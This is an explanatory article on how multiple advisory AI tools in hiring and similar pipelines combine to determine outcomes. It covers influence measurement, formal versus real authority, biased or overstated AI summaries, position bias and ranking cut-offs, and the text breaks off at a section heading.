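# How advisory AI outputs combine to decide outcomes in multi-step pipelines

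## A decision built from several pieces of AI advice

Employers, lenders, hospitals and public agencies often use more than one AI tool to help them make a single decision about a person. One tool may draft the criteria, another may sort the files and another may recommend an answer. Each tool counts as advisory because a person keeps the formal power to decide, but it is harder to say how much of the outcome that person still determines.

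Hiring is one of the better documented cases. In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiters and divided their work into five stages: job design, sourcing, screening, interviewing and the offer. The software the recruiters mentioned had AI functions at every stage except the offer. In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) report more than 250 commercial AI tools for human resources and note that different vendors often build the parts of a single employer's system.

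### Five tools and one manager

Suppose one vacancy draws 1,000 applicants. Five AI tools handle the work between the decision to recruit and the manager's choice of one person.

| Tool | Receives | Produces | Why it counts as advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting tool | The manager's notes on the job | A job description and selection criteria | The manager can rewrite them |
| Organising tool | 1,000 CVs | A uniform record for each applicant: jobs, dates, skills, qualifications | The original CVs stay on file |
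| Ranking tool | The criteria and 1,000 records | An ordered list, whose top 50 go forward | A recruiter can look further down the list |
| Summarising tool | The files of those 50 | A short summary of each | Anyone can open the full file |
| Scoring tool | Recorded interviews with the 50, and the criteria | A score for each and five recommended names | The manager can hire someone else, or nobody |

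These tasks are all ordinary. *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for recruitment AI, tests models on writing a job description from job constraints, assigning CVs to categories, ranking candidates for a job, and judging how well a CV fits a job, with an analysis.

The manager at the end of the process sees only five of the 1,000 names, described in the summarising tool's words and scored against the drafting tool's criteria, even though every entry in the table's last column is true. Recruiters do not seem to see this as a loss of control. One director of recruitment told Surati and colleagues that AI makes no "real decisions in hiring" at their company. Another recruiter, whose AI tool screens candidates first, called it "basically like a filter" and saw no need to double-check whom it removed. The evidence is 22 people's accounts of their own habits, so it cannot show how common the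 pattern is.

A *component* is one AI tool or model performing one step, such as ranking. A *pipeline* is a sequence of components and people that ends in a decision, with each step's output feeding the next. An *advisory output* is an AI output that informs a decision that someone or something else has the formal power to make. An output can be advisory even if no person sees it before the next step, as when the list of 50 goes straight into the summarising tool.

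*Deference* means adopting a recommendation because a tool or a person gave it, beyond what one's own reading of the case supports. A manager who meets the five finalists, thinks the fourth on the list is the best and still hires the first is deferring, but one who reads the evidence and happens to agree with the list is not. A tool can also shape an outcome without any deference. If nobody opens the files of the 950 applicants below the cut-off, the ranking excludes them without overriding anyone's view, because no one has formed one.

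### Testing influence by replacement

The usual way to test whether a tool made a difference to an outcome is to replace the tool's output with something else and see whether the outcome changes.

Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, developed this test for the inputs of a single decision system. They imagine a moving company whose software approves 20% of the women who apply. Gender and the ability to lift heavy weights are correlated in the data, so an analyst cannot tell from the approval rates alone which of them the software uses. The analyst replaces each woman's recorded gender with a random value, and the number of women approved stays the same. When the analyst randomizes lifting ability instead, women's hiring rises by 20%. This shows that the software was using lifting ability and that gender had no influence of its own.

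One can apply Datta and colleagues' test to a pipeline by replacing components' outputs instead of inputs. *Single-component influence* is the share of cases whose outcome would change if one replaced one component's output with a stated reference output and left the other components unchanged. In the hiring example, a case is one vacancy and its outcome is who gets the job. Suppose that for each of 100 vacancies, an experienced recruiter picks 50 applicants from the same 1,000, and these replace the ranking tool's 50. The later tools and the manager then work on the new group as usual. If a different person gets the job in 30 of the vacancies, the ranking tool's influence is 30%.

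That figure depends on the reference used for comparison and the unit of counting. Using 50 names drawn at random would probably change the hire far more often than using 50 names from a rival vendor's ranking tool, so a percentage is hard to interpret without its reference. Swapping one hire for another changes the result for only two of the 1,000 applicants, or 0.2%, so a tool that altered the hire in every vacancy would look negligible if we counted applicants instead of vacancies.

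*Joint influence* is the share of cases whose outcome would change if all the AI components' outputs were replaced together. It can be large even when the share for each component alone is small. Datta and colleagues built a measure for sets of inputs because inputs with little effect individually can have a large effect as a group. Suppose the ranking tool and the scoring tool both give high marks to applicants from large firms. If only the ranking is replaced, the scoring tool still lifts large-firm applicants into the final five. If only the scores are replaced, the 50 candidates already come almost entirely from large firms. Either replacement alone may leave the hire unchanged, while replacing both leads to a different hire. Testing the tools separately would therefore make both seem unimportant. How the separate figures relate to the joint one depends on how the stages connect, so adding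 them doesn't give the joint influence.

Joint influence becomes *decisive influence* when it is so large that the formal decision-maker seldom determines the outcome independently of the AI outputs. The definition sets no percentage, so what counts as "seldom" is open to argument. A manager determines a hire independently if they would have hired the same person whatever the tools produced, but not if they pick the best of whichever five names the tools supply, however carefully they choose.

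### The right to decide and control over the decision

Economists Aghion and Tirole described this split in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). They distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. In their example, a company's shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

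Their model explains why a sensible superior would do this. A superior and a subordinate have to choose one project from several that look identical at the start. At least one of the projects is bad enough that the superior would rather do nothing than guess. The superior can study the projects, at some cost in effort, and learns their value with probability *E*. The subordinate learns it with probability *e*. A superior who knows the values picks her favourite project, which is worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate knows, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth α*B* to her on average. The number α lies above 0 and goes up to 1, and measures how well their interests agree. She is free to refuse the proposal, but refusal leaves her with nothing, so she accepts. Before one subtracts the cost of her own effort, her expected payoff is

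*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

In an invented example, the superior is informed 10% of the time, the subordinate is informed 90% of the time, and α is 0.8. She then chooses for herself in 10% of cases and accepts his proposal in 81%. In the remaining 9%, neither is informed and nothing happens. The subordinate therefore has real authority in 81% of cases, although he never has formal authority. The superior is deferring by the definition given earlier, and she is right to, because her average payoff is about 0.75*B*, compared with 0.1*B* if she ignored every proposal.

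In the model, the superior's gain from a little more checking is proportional to (1 − α*e*)*B*. This gain shrinks as the subordinate becomes better informed or more closely aligned with her, so she checks a better adviser less. She also learns less about each person's work when she has many subordinates, and urgency leaves her less time to check. Aghion and Tirole add that external members of a thesis jury who get involved only once the thesis is finished usually have to accept it. The hiring manager who joins at the last stage, with five names left and a post to fill, is in much the same position.

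The model fits AI tools imperfectly. A ranking tool has no career to advance, so α has to stand for something else, presumably how closely what the developers built the tool to reward matches what the manager wants. The model also assumes that the superior knows α. An employer often does not, because vendors tend to supply high-level summaries instead of detailed documentation, as Sharma and Molamohammadi observe. The superior's complete passivity when uninformed depends on the assumption that no project the subordinate proposes is worse for her than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole point out that if some proposals could do real damage, she can use her formal authority to demand evidence before approving. A manager has good reason to do that if a bad hire is worse than an empty post.

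The part about information does carry over. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction to commercial AI systems and argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even where managers keep the final sign-off. Park adds that the vendor's training limits which recommendations the system will produce, and that the organisation using it cannot renegotiate those limits. Some of the control may therefore rest with the vendor, even though it does not know about the vacancy.

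A signature is therefore weak evidence that the signer controlled the decision. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams, treats human approval as substantive only when the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, request further checks, and override or escalate the recommendation. The hiring manager may well meet that standard for the five finalists, but meeting it for the other 995 applicants would require deliberately searching files that the process gave the manager no reason to open.

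### Influence and harm

Showing that AI advice influenced the hire, meaning that the outcome would otherwise have been different, does not show that it caused harm. Judging whether the outcome was worse requires a standard for a good outcome, such as later job performance or equal treatment of equally qualified applicants.

Surati and colleagues interviewed a chief executive who had not wanted to hire one applicant because someone on the team already knew her. ChatGPT put her on the shortlist, she did very well on the take-home assessments, and she got the job. The chief executive was glad that the tool was "not biased". If this account is right, the AI output changed the outcome, quite possibly for the better. This is an anecdote, since nobody checked what would have happened otherwise, but it is a fair example of influence that few people would want to remove.

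Overriding good advice can also make decisions worse. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, argues that an executive's confidence or intuition does not by itself justify rejecting an accurate recommendation. Hill also cites a 2024 synthesis of experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI did no better, on average, than whichever of the two performed better alone. If a hiring tool is more accurate than the manager using it, a manager who intervenes often may make the hires worse.

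Influence still matters for harm because it determines how much a mistake affects outcomes. A biased score has no effect if the manager ignores it, but if the pipeline has decisive influence, the bias affects who is hired for that vacancy and every other one the employer fills the same way.

A poor decision can result even when every component works correctly. Hill describes an analyst who writes a careful assessment, an AI system that summarises it accurately, a manager who turns the summary into a briefing and an executive who approves the recommendation. Stated assumptions and doubts can weaken at each handover until the grounds for the executive's decision no longer support it. Hill calls this loss *qualification attrition*. In the hiring example, the organising tool might mark an applicant's employment dates as uncertain, the summary might omit the mark for brevity, and the manager might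 then treat an apparent career gap as fact. Hill's account is theoretical and does not measure how often such losses occur.

### One test per tool

Laws and company policies commonly manage these dangers through *risk classification*, which assigns an AI system to a legal or organisational risk tier that determines which duties apply to it. The tier depends heavily on what counts as the system, and a vendor that sells only the organising tool will want to classify only that tool.

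Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that testing each tool alone can miss discrimination. In their example, a CV parser (the organising tool here) may show no bias when tested alone but still contribute to discrimination when an employer combines it with a particular ranking algorithm and cut-off. Career breaks could cause this. The parser passes its test because it records breaks equally accurately for men and women, but the ranking tool takes a few points off for each break. With a cut-off at 50 out of 1,000, losing a few points is enough to exclude someone, and more women than men have taken time out to raise children. Sharma and Molamohammadi base their conclusion on a review of research and regulation and did not test a live pipeline. They also think the problem would remain even if the companies involved cooperated fully, because no single company can see enough to audit the whole pipeline.

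Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, reports that under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a hiring tool may be high-risk if it materially influences the decision, even when a person makes the final choice. This leaves open whether to measure the influence of the individual tool or of the whole pipeline.

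A pipeline can in principle be high-risk even if each component passes a risk test alone, as the two tools that both favoured large-firm applicants show. Whether this happens in real pipelines depends on how people use the criteria, lists, summaries and scores they receive.

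## How AI-written criteria and summaries shape what people judge

AI tools that draft selection criteria and summarise applications largely determine what a hiring manager looks for and what evidence the manager sees. The drafting tool does this without assessing any applicant, and the summarising tool can do it without recommending one. An employer listing the places where AI affects its hiring could easily leave both tools out, because they are used before anyone thinks of the process as a decision.

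Surati and colleagues interviewed the 22 recruiters in their study for about an hour each between September and December 2025, asking them to reconstruct their most recent hire. The recruiters felt in control, but they described using AI to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring rubrics, and to summarise CVs and interviews. Surati and colleagues call the technology an "invisible architect" because it builds the framework for the decision and recruiters seldom notice its influence.

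The sample is small and leaves out recruiters who avoid AI and anyone outside the US. The researchers messaged 560 people who had reported using generative AI in hiring, and only 19 took part. Two more participants came through referrals, and one was a professional acquaintance. The accounts are recollections, and three participants withheld details because of company policy. Most importantly, the researchers did not measure any effect on hires.

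### Job criteria

A job description is usually based on a conversation or a set of examples. One director of recruitment described an AI system that finds patterns among the people the company has been talking to, builds an "ideal profile" from them, and uses it to produce a job description and an interview plan. Another director has Google's Gemini transcribe a conversation with the hiring manager and sort it into themes. The team then uses AI to generate questions and rubrics, and the director said "we don't have to do too much beyond that".

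The finished job description usually lists the requirements without the reasons for them. Suppose the manager says five years' experience would be nice, but two would do for someone who has run a warehouse. If the tool writes "five years' experience required", a recruiter cannot tell that the manager was flexible. The recruiter also cannot tell which requirements came from the manager, which the tool inferred from earlier candidates, and which are stock phrases.

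The manager can still correct the description by checking it against the notes or the recording, but the applicants are much harder to recover. Someone with two years' experience who reads the advertisement and doesn't apply leaves no file, so no later check of the files will reveal the loss.

### Interview rubrics

A rubric lists what interviewers should score. AI tools often write rubrics from the job description, and these rubrics repeat any errors in the description. The tool may also add its own. One director told Surati and colleagues about a team that used an AI-written rubric without reviewing it. The seventh item did not belong, but nobody noticed until the team wondered whether they should have asked candidates about it. By then, the rubric had led to inappropriate rankings.

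An unnecessary rubric item is easier to fix than a missing one, because the team can delete it and score the candidates again. If the rubric leaves out something important, the interviewers probably won't ask about it, so the recording will contain no evidence on it and the team could get that evidence only from another interview.

People also write careless rubrics, and nothing in these interviews shows that the AI-written ones are worse. But managers may give AI-written rubrics less thought, because they can skim items that they would have had to think about at least once if they had written them themselves.

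### Case summaries and the limit on what a reader can know

An AI tool writes a case summary from a file or transcript, following an instruction about what to extract. One senior recruiter asks an AI tool to summarise things such as a candidate's experience with large corporate clients, and copies the answer into the candidate's scorecard. Anything else the candidate said stays in the transcript. Someone who reads only the scorecard can't tell whether the candidate said nothing else of interest or said something the recruiter didn't ask the tool to summarise.

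A result from information theory, the *data processing inequality*, makes this limit exact. Let *X* be the facts of the case, *F* the file, *S* a summary that a tool writes from the file, and *J* the judgement of a reader who sees only the summary. The facts then reach the reader along a single path:

*X* → *F* → *S* → *J*.

Write *I*(*A*; *B*) for the *mutual information* between two things, which is how much learning one of them reduces uncertainty about the other, on average. The inequality is

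*I*(*X*; *J*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *S*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *F*).

A reader who sees only a summary of a case can't learn facts about it that the summary leaves out. Rereading the summary carefully or passing it to a second AI tool won't recover them. Experience with other candidates helps the reader interpret the summary, but it can't supply a missing fact about this candidate.

The inequality means that no one can recover a relevant fact from a summary that omits it, whether a person or an AI wrote the summary. It does not imply that summaries lead to worse decisions. A summary that drops a candidate's hobbies may keep everything relevant to the job, and a tired reader may take in less from 50 pages than from one good page.

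The summary limits which facts can inform the reader's judgement, unless the reader opens the original file.

### A career gap with a missing explanation

Suppose ten of the 50 applicants on the hiring manager's list have been out of work for more than a year. Six explain why in a covering letter. One was caring for a parent, for example, and another was ill. The other four give no reason. The manager is happy to consider applicants who explain the gap but would reject those who don't.

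The summarising tool writes "career gap of more than one year" for all ten and leaves out the letters. Unless something else in the summaries indicates the reasons, the manager can't separate the six from the four. Rejecting all ten would exclude six people the manager would have wanted to consider. Keeping all ten would make fewer mistakes, but it would still let through four people the manager would have rejected. Opening all ten files, at five minutes each, would take 50 minutes and prevent these mistakes.

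The manager is unlikely to spend those 50 minutes without some sign that the files contain more. Adding three words to the summary, as in "Career gap, see covering letter", would give that sign. In this example, even leaving out the gap would be better for the applicants who explained theirs, because a gap without its explanation looks worse than no mention of either.

The criteria can make this problem more likely. If the drafting tool has put "stable employment history" in the rubric, a tool that summarises applications against that rubric is more likely to include the employment gap than the letter. The manager may then reject a carer for a reason they would not endorse, even though every sentence in the summary is true.

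### What language models leave out

In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) tested for this kind of omission in 617 descriptions of older people's care needs, written by social workers in London. Rickman made a second version of each description with the gender swapped and had four language models summarise both versions at six length settings. Because each pair differed only in gender, any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the model.

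Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences between summaries about men and women, but Google's Gemma did. Gemma used "complex" 167 times in summaries about men and 105 times in those about women, usually to describe their medical histories. In one pair of summaries, the man's listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "subsequent health complications".

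Rickman also checked whether the models had invented illnesses for the men. A search for 54 medical terms, covering about 1.6 million opportunities for error, found 18 cases across all four models. The main problem was therefore omission, which is harder for a reader to catch because a care manager could check every statement in the woman's summary against her file and find nothing false.

The average difference was much smaller than in the starkest examples. Gemma used about 5% more physical-health words and about 8% more mental-health words for men than for women. Rickman argues that this could lead to unequal care but did not test care managers' decisions. An in-person assessment would also correct some of the first impressions. Both newer models were small and dated from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about any particular model in use now. They do show that two models of similar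 size and age can differ a great deal on the same files.

In *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) tested whether biased summaries could change who gets an interview. They generated 250 CVs for a social work job and made four versions of each, identical except for a stereotypically white, Black, Asian or Hispanic name. Small language models summarised the CVs, and another language model played the hiring manager. With summaries from Llama 2, the simulated manager selected white candidates at a rate about 5% higher than Black or Hispanic candidates. With summaries from Gemma 2, the largest gap between groups was below 2%.

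To check whether the simulated manager was reacting to the names themselves, the researchers removed the names before Llama 2 wrote its summaries and restored them before the manager read them. The bias fell significantly, which suggests that the summaries were its main source. But the manager was a language model throughout, and Zollo and colleagues say they did not intend a realistic simulation of hiring.

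Their result on summary quality is perhaps more useful to anyone buying such a tool. They used ROUGE, a standard score that measures how closely a summary's wording matches a reference summary. Scores were nearly equal across racial groups for every model, so Llama 2 would have passed a fairness check based on them. In one pair from another model, the summary for "Diego Hernandez" scored higher than the one for "John Harris" but left out the two job titles that Harris's summary included, and the simulated manager interviewed Harris but not Hernandez.

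### What language models overstate

Summaries can also drop qualifications, as in Hill's account of qualification attrition. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific abstracts and articles. They counted three kinds of broadening: extending a result about certain patients to patients in general, changing a past-tense finding to the present tense, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

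When summarizing medical abstracts, ChatGPT (GPT-4o) broadened the claim in 48% of summaries, DeepSeek in 29% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 14%. When the researchers told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the rates rose to 61% for ChatGPT and 67% for DeepSeek, but fell to 8% for Claude. An employer therefore can't assume that asking a model to be accurate will make its summaries more accurate.

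People who summarise research also overstate it, so Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models with experts who had summarised the same 100 medical articles for a physicians' publication. The odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts'. Some of these changes are harmless, since a present-tense verb may not mislead anyone. The researchers did not judge whether the broader claims were true. The study also covers only models from March 2025 or earlier.

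The same change of wording would matter in a summary of a job interview, which that study didn't cover. If "struggled with one question about budgets" becomes "weak on budgets", the summary replaces an observation that a manager can weigh with a verdict, and a manager who reads only the verdict doesn't know that it rests on one question.

A summary can shift emphasis even when it preserves each claim. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) tested 27 models on news stories and found that AI summaries often showed more framing (selective emphasis and omission) than summaries written by people.

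### Whether a summary changes the reader's decision

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) measured how often AI summaries change the tone of a text and how that affects readers. Averaged over the models they tested, the tone changed in 26% of cases. They also had 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for readers of the originals, according to *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, UC San Diego's account of the work.

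That gap of 32 percentage points is very large, but the researchers deliberately picked summaries with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive, which are rare. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, an earlier version of the work by Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), breaks the changes down for four models. Between 1.6% and 4% of product-review summaries changed from positive to negative or the reverse. The most common change was from positive to neutral.

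Some of the other changes look defensible. In one example, a reviewer praises a tablet at length and then returns it because it has too little storage. The summary mentions the praise, the faults and the return. The study's classifier counted this as a change from neutral to negative, but many readers would call the summary fair. The 26% figure therefore probably overestimates how often a summary would mislead someone, though the purchase experiment shows how much the worst cases can matter.

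*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) bears more directly on the original file, because its participants saw both the summary and its sources. The researchers showed 278 people four products, such as a camera and a dog leash. Each person rated a product after reading the seller's description, and again after each of two further items: an AI summary of customer reviews and a set of four actual reviews. The researchers edited real Amazon summaries by hand to make a positive and a negative version of each.

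The estimates imply that a summary moved people's attitudes towards its verdict by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when they saw it before the reviews, and by about 0.4 points when they saw it after. Negative summaries had much more effect than positive ones, especially when people saw them first. That may partly be because the seller's description had left opinions with more room to fall than to rise. Reviews had a similar influence whether people saw them before or after the summary, and when the two conflicted, people moved more towards the reviews.

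Opening the file to read the originals can correct an impression that a summary has already made. But participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful and often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them. If recruiters are similar, their confidence that a summary is only an aid is weak evidence that this is true.

The purchases in that study were imaginary, and everyone saw the four short original reviews. A hiring manager has more at stake, which might encourage checking the originals, but also has far more to read. Summaries also influence judgments outside shopping. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Spiro (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on publicly debated issues. Those who saw an AI summary reported attitudes and policy support closer to its stance than those who saw none.

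### How often people open the file

In recruitment, people seem to seldom read the original material, although the evidence is a handful of remarks. One recruiter in the study by Surati and colleagues gives the hiring manager AI summaries of interviews and keeps the full transcripts available. "It's very uncommon that someone will actually go and review them," the recruiter said. A chief executive, asked about reading CVs by hand, replied, "I'm not going to read that."

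The UK's asylum system is a harder test of whether summaries shape decisions, because its officials have a duty to read the file. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a pilot of a tool that summarises asylum interviews, whose transcripts can exceed 50 pages. Officials with the tool spent 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing transcripts than a comparison group. In a sample of decisions, quality was similar in both groups, and none of the 11 officials interviewed about the tool felt that the summary had influenced their decisions.

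These results are weaker than they look. Specialists checked every summary before the officials saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilot could not show what happens when someone reads a bad summary. The officials felt they were not influenced, but they would be expected to feel that way if they were like Wang and colleagues' participants. The summaries also did not show where in the transcript each point came from, so an official who doubted a sentence had to search for its source.

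The tool came into regular use in April 2026. Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, said that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. The prior check on every summary has apparently ended. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published by the campaign group Open Rights Group in October 2026, reported that Home Office experts had checked only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July, and that the error rate in samples was higher than in the pilot. Illingworth (2026), in the blog post *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reported that 45 of 203 checked summaries (22%) failed. The Home Office has not published its marking form, so it is unclear whether "failed" means the same as it did in the pilot.

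Officials can catch these errors if they read every transcript in full. The 23-minute saving may mean that some don't, or it may come from officials who read the transcript weeks earlier and used the summary as a reminder instead of rereading it. Because the evaluation relied on officials' reports about their own work, it is hard to tell whether they skipped the first reading or only a second one.

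## How filters and rankings decide who is considered

A manager can correct a misleading summary by opening the applicant's file, but only for applicants the manager hears about. In the hiring example, the ranking tool largely determines which applicants those are, because it forwards only 50 of the 1,000.

A cut-off turns a score into a rejection, sometimes because of a tiny difference. For *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) collected the relevance scores that TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, gave to ten workers in one search. The fourth worker scored 0.8485 and the fifth 0.8481. An employer who looked only at the top four would not see the fifth, although the two had equally good ratings and the fifth had completed 158 tasks, compared with 41 for the fourth.

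Some rankings also get larger differences between candidates wrong. Castleman (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, found that many language models could not consistently pick the more qualified candidate's CV. When two candidates were equally qualified, the models did not reliably decline to choose.

### Rejections that nobody reviews

A recruiter finds out that the ranking tool let a weak applicant through by reading the file, but sees no sign when the tool leaves out a strong one.

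Suppose a recruiter reads the 50 files and finds 40 good candidates. The recruiter can tell that ten places went to weak applicants, but the files don't show whether the other 950 applicants include a hundred people better than those 40 or none.

An employer could find out by reading a random sample of the rejected files. If 100 of the 950 were better than the 40, a sample of 50 would include about five of them. Without a check like this, a tool that wrongly rejects many people can earn a good reputation, because everyone who judges it sees only the applicants it passed.

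### Ranked lists without a cut-off

A *hard filter* removes some applicants before the next reviewer sees them. A ranked list keeps every applicant and changes only the order, so the reviewer could in principle read to the end.

*Prioritize, Don't Decide* (Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues, 2026) describes a CV sorter at a Dutch platform for academic jobs. A hiring committee labels a few CVs as relevant or irrelevant, and the tool reorders the rest after each label. In a test on 300 synthetic CVs, half of them relevant, a committee following the tool's order would have seen 95% of the relevant ones after reading 49% of the pile. To see as many, it would have to read 95% of the pile in an arbitrary order, or 47.5% in a perfect order.

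Mohammadi and colleagues found a flaw in the first version of this test. The language model that generated the CVs had written longer ones for stronger candidates, so sorting by length alone put the 75 best at the top. The researchers then generated a new set with the same target length for every CV. After 24 labels, reading 48% of the pile in the tool's order was still enough to find 95% of the relevant CVs.

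The tool leaves every decision to the committee, but it saves reading time only if the committee stops partway. If the committee reads everything, it gets the smaller benefit of reading the promising files while it is still fresh. Stopping at 49% creates a cut-off that leaves about seven relevant CVs unread, and the committee can't tell that it has reached the 95% mark without reading on. The test was a simulation with no human readers, so it doesn't show where real committees stop.

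### Position bias

Order can matter even when people see the whole list. *Position bias* is the tendency to choose something because of where it appears.

*It's Good to be First* provides one of the cleaner demonstrations that an item's position in a list affects how much attention it gets. The paper examines a weekly email in which the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organisation, lists its new working papers for more than 23,000 subscribers. The order depends on random factors, so the first paper should be no better on average than the others. Even so, readers were about 30% more likely to view, download and cite it over the next two years. The last paper also got extra attention, so the tendency to stop reading partway down can't be the only explanation.

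Sühr and colleagues tested how the order of candidates affects hiring. They asked 1,079 people to act as employers and, for each of three jobs, pick four workers in order of preference from a one-page list of ten. Each list included three women, mostly near the bottom of TaskRabbit's ranking. Participants saw TaskRabbit's order, a random order or an order adjusted to move women up. The table gives the percentage of first choices that went to women.

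| Job | TaskRabbit's order | Random order | Adjusted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |

The candidates were the same throughout, so these differences come from the order. The order had less effect on participants' full selections of four candidates. For moving assistance, women's share of those selections rose only from 23.3% under TaskRabbit's order to 27.3% under a random one. But an employer with one vacancy cares mainly about the first choice. In the simpler of the researchers' statistical models, ranking about three places lower roughly halved a candidate's odds of being chosen first, with gender, reviews, reliability and experience held equal.

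Some of this may have been sensible, because the researchers told participants that an algorithm had analysed fuller CVs than the ones on the screen, so a high rank was a reason to think well of someone. The participants were also online workers who spent about six minutes on the study, and a real employer would probably look more carefully. But the participants had only ten candidates to compare on one page, which is much easier than comparing 1,000.

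Language models show position bias too, which matters when one tool passes a list to the next. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) asked 22 models to choose between two CVs for the same job. The models picked the first CV in 63.5% of about 30,700 decisions, and 21 of the 22 favoured it. The CVs were synthetic and closely matched, so their order had more chance to affect the choice than it would between a strong applicant and a weak one.

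Rozado's models date from 2024 and 2025, but *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 CVs and found that their comparisons still depended on the order of the CVs. Scoring each CV separately avoids this order effect. In the hiring example, if the scoring tool compares the 50 candidates in the ranking tool's order, a high rank could help an applicant twice.

### How much narrowing the tools do

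The tools have done most of the narrowing by the time the manager receives five names. We can measure this narrowing in *bits*, where one bit halves the number of possibilities. Going from *N* candidates to *n* takes log₂(*N*/*n*) bits. Picking one person from 1,000 takes log₂(1,000), or about 10.0 bits, because halving 1,000 ten times leaves roughly one.

| Step | Candidates before | Candidates after | Bits |
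|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking tool | 1,000 | 50 | 4.3 |
| Scoring tool | 50 | 5 | 3.3 |
| Manager | 5 | 1 | 2.3 |

Together, the two tools remove log₂(1,000/5) ≈ 7.6 bits, and the manager's choice removes the remaining 2.3 or so. The split is more lopsided by headcount, since the tools remove 995 people and the manager removes four. The manager's share is larger in bits because bits measure proportional reductions, so going from five candidates to one counts as much as going from 1,000 to 200.

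An employer could increase people's share of the selection by bringing them in earlier. If a recruiter read all 50 files and picked the five without the scoring tool, people would supply 5.6 of the 10 bits.

These figures measure how much each step narrows the pool, not the quality of the selection. Picking five applicants at random would also remove 7.6 bits. The calculation also assumes that the manager considers only the five names on the list. A manager who searches the other 995 applicants contributes more than 2.3 bits to the choice.

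Narrowing also differs from joint influence, which depends on what would have happened with other outputs. If the manager would have hired the same person after reading all 1,000 files, the tools saved a lot of work without changing the result. Any competent screener would also remove applicants who lack a licence that the law requires for the job. If 700 applicants lack one, that leaves log₂(300/5) = 5.9 bits of narrowing that another tool or person might have done differently.

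### Recruiters who can search beyond the list

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for suitable people and contact them about vacancies. Since 2023, an AI recommender has shown them a list of 100 candidates for each job before they search. They can assess the list and then run their own searches, or skip it and go straight to searching.

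Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, compared the gender balance of the results across 58,765 jobs between April 2023 and July 2025. They divided a woman's chance of selection by a man's, among all the CVs online at the time, so a ratio of 0.7 means that a woman had 70% of a man's chance.

The AI recommendations alone had the lowest ratios. The full list of 100 had a ratio of 0.642. The ratio would have been 0.699 if Jobindex had contacted people from the top of the list, in the same number as the recruiter actually contacted for that job. The next table covers the candidates whose entries recruiters saw, those whose details they opened, and those they contacted.

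| Route | Saw | Opened | Contacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters who skipped the AI list | 0.687 | 0.693 | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who used the AI list, all candidates | 0.734 | 0.783 | 0.854 |
| Of these, candidates from the AI list | 0.650 | 0.743 | 0.791 |
| Of these, candidates from later searches | 0.754 | 0.792 | 0.876 |

Recruiters who used the AI list reached a better balance than the AI alone or recruiters who worked without it. The candidates they chose from the list were better balanced than the list itself, and those they found outside it were better balanced still. The ratio also rose at each step from seeing a candidate to contacting them. Kaya and Bogers suggest that closer attention to candidates leads to fairer choices, although the system hid names, photos and gender from the recruiters.

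The advantage of combining the two is less certain than it looks in the table, because recruiters chose which jobs to use the AI for, often based on the industry and how hard the job looked. The AI's recommendations provide a rough check. Its top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 in the jobs where recruiters used the list and 0.699 across all jobs, which implies about 0.68 where they skipped it. So a gap of roughly 0.03 seems to have existed before recruiters picked any candidates, and it could explain much of the 0.04 between 0.813 and 0.854. The finding that recruiters improved on the AI's list is more secure, because it comes from comparing choices within the same jobs.

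A ratio below 1 doesn't prove discrimination either, because the comparison covers everyone in the database, including people who don't want the job or aren't qualified for it. Within occupations, the ratio was 0.59 for electricians, 0.73 for childcare workers and 2.43 for medical secretaries. Men had the advantage in about 85% of the 87 job categories. Jobindex also has no data on who got the jobs, so the study only covers who was contacted.

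The 0.876 figure is probably the most relevant one for a hiring manager with five names. The best balance came from searches outside the AI's list, which the manager can't reproduce by choosing carefully among the five.

### CVs in the screening model's own style

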